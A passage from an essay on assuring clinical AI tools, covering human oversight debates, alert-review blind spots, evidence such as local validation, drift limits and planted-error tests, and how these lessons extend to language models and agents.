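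High-risk systems already in use by then will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Waiting for a design change is a poor way to catch drift, since EuroSCORE drifted for years without one.

### The argument about human oversight

Some researchers doubt that requirements like Article 14 achieve much. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They build on a 2022 paper by Ben Green, who argued that human oversight policies rest on an unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He also thought the policies could do harm, because an agency that has appointed a human overseer can adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid responsibility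 for the results.

Wilson and colleagues note that some rights under European data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Adding a reviewer who approves every output without reading it might therefore remove those rights.

A review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in tasks that involved making a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. When the AI alone was better than the people alone, combining them lowered performance.

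Wilson and colleagues' conclusion that better models may lead to poorer outcomes doesn't follow. Suppose a doctor is right about 70% of patients, a model about 90%, and the doctor using the model about 85%. The combination is worse than the model alone, but patients are better off than with the doctor alone. A hospital in this position should find out which correct recommendations its doctors are rejecting, rather than go back to a weaker model.

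The WISeR pilot also provides direct evidence that human review can change many decisions. In six states, it uses AI to help decide whether Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, will approve a treatment in advance. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. If the clinicians let every AI approval stand, they reversed 22 of every 38 refusals, or 58%. The vendors earn part of their pay from the savings on denied care, which makes an independent check particularly important. These figures don't show whether the reversals were right, and a review of refusals alone would miss any treatment that the AI wrongly approved.

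A person is also needed to notice facts that a clinical score leaves out, such as chemotherapy, and to ask what the patient wants. A clinician can do both without being more accurate than the score on average.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept much of the criticism but still defend oversight. They acknowledge that overseers miss errors, introduce new ones, and are sometimes responsible for preventing harm without having the power to do so. They propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood or severity of harm. They also divide the work into layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one AI report, a developer might watch for drift across thousands of reports, and a compliance officer might order retraining. The first two correspond to case-level and system-level oversight.

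Assurers should judge oversight by its effect, although this is a demanding standard. When they read that "a clinician reviews every output", they should ask what the clinician's error rate is, as they would for any other component of the system.

### What a reviewer of alerts can't see

A hypothetical hospital has 10,000 admissions a year, in which 400 patients deteriorate. Its alert has a sensitivity of 50%, so it flags 200 of the 400. The alert's positive predictive value is 20%, so those 200 are a fifth of all alerts, and the total is 1,000.

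| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| No alert | 200 | 8,800 | 9,000 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The hospital asks a nurse to review every alert before anyone acts on it. The nurse can dismiss the 800 false alarms, which is useful, but never sees the 200 patients whom the alert missed. The best possible result for the whole arrangement is:

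share caught = sensitivity × share of correct alerts that the reviewer accepts

A perfect reviewer would leave this at 50%. A reviewer who wrongly dismissed a tenth of the correct alerts would lower it to 45%. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing the alerts would take 167 hours a year, including 133 hours on false alarms.

Ward staff may notice some of the missed patients without an alert. They will notice fewer if the absence of an alert reassures them, as it may have reassured some clinicians in the experiment that withheld AI scores.

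The hospital could look for missed patients by reading the records of people without an alert, but only one in 45 of them deteriorated. Starting with the 400 patients who deteriorated and checking which of them had an alert beforehand would take much less work. This check comes too late to help those patients, but it measures sensitivity directly and may show what the missed patients had in common. It also depends on the hospital recording the outcome, and a blood clot that nobody scanned for may not be in the records.

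The same calculation applies whenever software chooses which cases a person checks. If a filter sends a chatbot's answers to a nurse only when they look dangerous, the hospital learns nothing from the nurse's corrections about the dangerous answers the filter missed.

### Evidence an assurer could demand

An assurer could be a hospital committee, an outside auditor or a regulator. The table lists seven kinds of evidence an assurer could ask for, each with a failure it might have prevented or exposed sooner.

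| Evidence | Failure it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Validation on local patients | The first Epic Sepsis Model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan | A statistician and past records with reliable outcomes |
| A check of the installed version | SystmOne's QRISK2 calculator had faulty codes for seven years | Entering records by hand, again after each update |
| Drift limits with a named owner | EuroSCORE predicted too many deaths for about a decade | Permanent collection of outcomes, and some false alarms |
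| Tests with planted errors | Clinicians did worse with wrong AI advice than with none | Many hours of clinicians' time |
| Override audits with outcomes | Prescribers overrode allergy and kidney alerts equally often, but mostly had good reason only with allergies | Expert reviewers and follow-up of patients |
| An impact study | Anaesthetists who saw risk estimates gave more drugs, and about as many patients were sick | Many wards or hospitals, often for a year or more |
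| Withdrawal criteria | Hospitals kept fall scores for years, and trials later removed them without an increase in falls | Another routine to replace the score, and the risk of losing a real benefit |

The amount of data needed for local validation depends mainly on how rare the problem is. The hospital in the example would need 2,500 admissions to observe 100 deteriorations. If the alert flagged half of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would still run from about 40% to 60%. A full year's 400 deteriorations would narrow the interval to between 45% and 55%. A small hospital might have to pool its records with others, and a pooled result is weaker evidence of how the alert performs at any one of them.

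For **the installed version**, somebody has to start from patients' records, enter the facts by hand and compare the results with what the software produced. If a fault affects 1% of patients, a random sample of 300 records has a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

At ten minutes each, 300 records take 50 hours, which is much less work than reviewing more than a quarter of a million patients afterwards, as English practices had to do. If the model is proprietary, the hospital needs a reference copy from the vendor to compare against.

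**Drift limits** have to allow for chance. Suppose a score predicts 50 deaths a quarter at a hospital. Even if the score is right, the actual number will be between about 36 and 64 in most quarters, so the ratio of observed to expected deaths can range from 0.72 to 1.28. The early British EuroSCORE ratio of 0.76 would have passed a quarterly check. Over a year, with 200 expected deaths, chance explains only ratios between about 0.86 and 1.14, so 0.76 would have stood out clearly.

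The named owner matters as much as the limit, because researchers published evidence against EuroSCORE for years before anyone replaced it. The owner needs the authority to change the score or switch it off. They also need enough judgement not to recalibrate automatically, because the ratio of observed to predicted deaths can also fall when a score has helped staff prevent deaths.

**Planted errors** test the clinician and the software together. The assurer mixes wrong recommendations into past cases and counts how many the clinicians catch. Using past cases puts no patient at risk. If the clinicians catch 70 out of 100 errors, their true catch rate is probably between 60% and 79%.

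Frequent errors put people on their guard, but a lower error rate requires more cases. If one case in ten contains an error, 100 errors require 1,000 cases, or about 83 hours at five minutes each. At the 2.3% error rate of the lung pathology trial, 100 errors require more than 4,300 cases and about 360 hours. Most hospitals will have to accept an unrealistically high error rate and treat the result as optimistic. Some of the errors should be in the inputs, since a clinician who can spot strange advice may still overlook a diagnosis missing from the inputs.

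An **override audit** also has to include advice that clinicians followed. Otherwise the assurer learns how often they rejected good advice but not how often they accepted bad advice. Nonalgorithmic suggests that hospitals record every override, every reversal and the length of each review. The length is useful because a reviewer who spends four seconds on each case is probably not reviewing it.

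Impact studies are the most expensive item, and most hospitals can't run one alone. SCREEN took 45 wards and nearly two years. The developer, or a group of hospitals, could pay for one study for everyone to use. A hospital that plans to introduce a tool ward by ward can cheaply get some of the benefit of an impact study by choosing the order of the wards at random, as SCREEN did. However, a single hospital will seldom have enough patients to detect an effect on deaths.

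Withdrawal criteria take almost no effort to write, and a hospital should write them before launch, while nobody's routine depends on the tool. It might withdraw an alert if its sensitivity falls below 40% for a full year, or if the hospital hasn't switched within 12 months of the vendor replacing the version. Many organisations kept using the first version of Epic's sepsis model for years after the second came out.

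Few tools justify all seven checks. For any tool that affects treatment, checking the installed version, validating it locally and agreeing when to withdraw it seem a reasonable minimum. The case for an impact study is stronger the more harm a wrong action could do and the more extra treatment the tool triggers. A published formula makes several of these checks easier, but it helps much less with finding out how clinicians respond to errors or whether patients benefit.

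### Where the comparison with language models and agents fails

A clinical score gives one number or one recommendation, which a statistician can compare with one outcome. A language model asked to summarise a patient's hospital stay may get the diagnosis right but the dose wrong, and leave out an allergy. AUROC and calibration slope don't measure such errors. The assurer has to decide which errors matter and have reviewers check a sample of summaries for them, and the reviewers will sometimes disagree.

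AI systems also change much faster than clinical scores. The logistic EuroSCORE went unchanged long enough for researchers to test it on ten years of operations. Gaube and colleagues list short development cycles among the new difficulties for oversight. A vendor might replace a language model several times during a trial as long as SCREEN, and evidence about one version is weak evidence about the next. Hospitals would need notice of each change and a stored set of cases for testing the new version before accepting it. This testing is easier than with scores in one respect, because a computer can rerun thousands of stored cases in hours if experts have already agreed on acceptable answers.

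A language model has no short formula to recalculate, so a hospital couldn't correct past results by hand the way American hospitals did for the kidney waiting list. Many language models can also give different answers when asked the same question twice.

The nearest substitute is a detailed log. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose an auditable chain that links the source data, recommendation, decision, action and effect. An auditor could use such a log to establish what a system did to a patient's record, but not why it did so or what a corrected system would have done.

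The largest difference between a clinical score and an AI agent is that a score does nothing until a clinician acts on it. An agent, meaning software that uses a model to carry out a task in several steps, might read a record, order a test, message the patient and book an appointment before anyone checks. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore treat a model's output, an agent's decision and its action as separate things to govern. Wilson and colleagues ask whether the machine waits for an instruction or acts unless somebody stops it. A clinician can override a score by ignoring it, but may have to notice an agent's mistake within seconds to override it.

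Small error rates also add up over many steps. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of 50 steps right, and the errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 50 right is:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

Real errors aren't independent, since an early mistake can cause later ones and an agent may repair some of its own. But the figure shows why a person can't review agents the way a doctor reviews a score. Someone who has to approve all 50 steps will soon approve them by habit, as prescribers dismiss drug alerts. Someone who sees only the final result may have no sign of what went wrong at step 12. It makes more sense to require approval before the few irreversible steps, such as sending a prescription, and to audit a random sample of the rest.

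The lessons about people and institutions carry over to AI better than the statistical ones. A language model can fail to receive a patient's allergy list, just as SystmOne's calculator failed to receive a diagnosis, and only someone who compares the model's inputs with the patient's record will find out. Reviewers who are shown only an agent's flagged actions still can't see the others. If anything, testing reviewers with planted errors is more useful with language models, because a fluent explanation may make a wrong answer harder to catch.

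Impact studies carry over too, since they don't depend on how the software works. Researchers can assign wards at random and count deaths or complications whether the wards use a three-item score or an agent. But if the model will be updated after the trial, the trial should test the whole arrangement, including how the hospital checks each new version and what staff do when the system is wrong.
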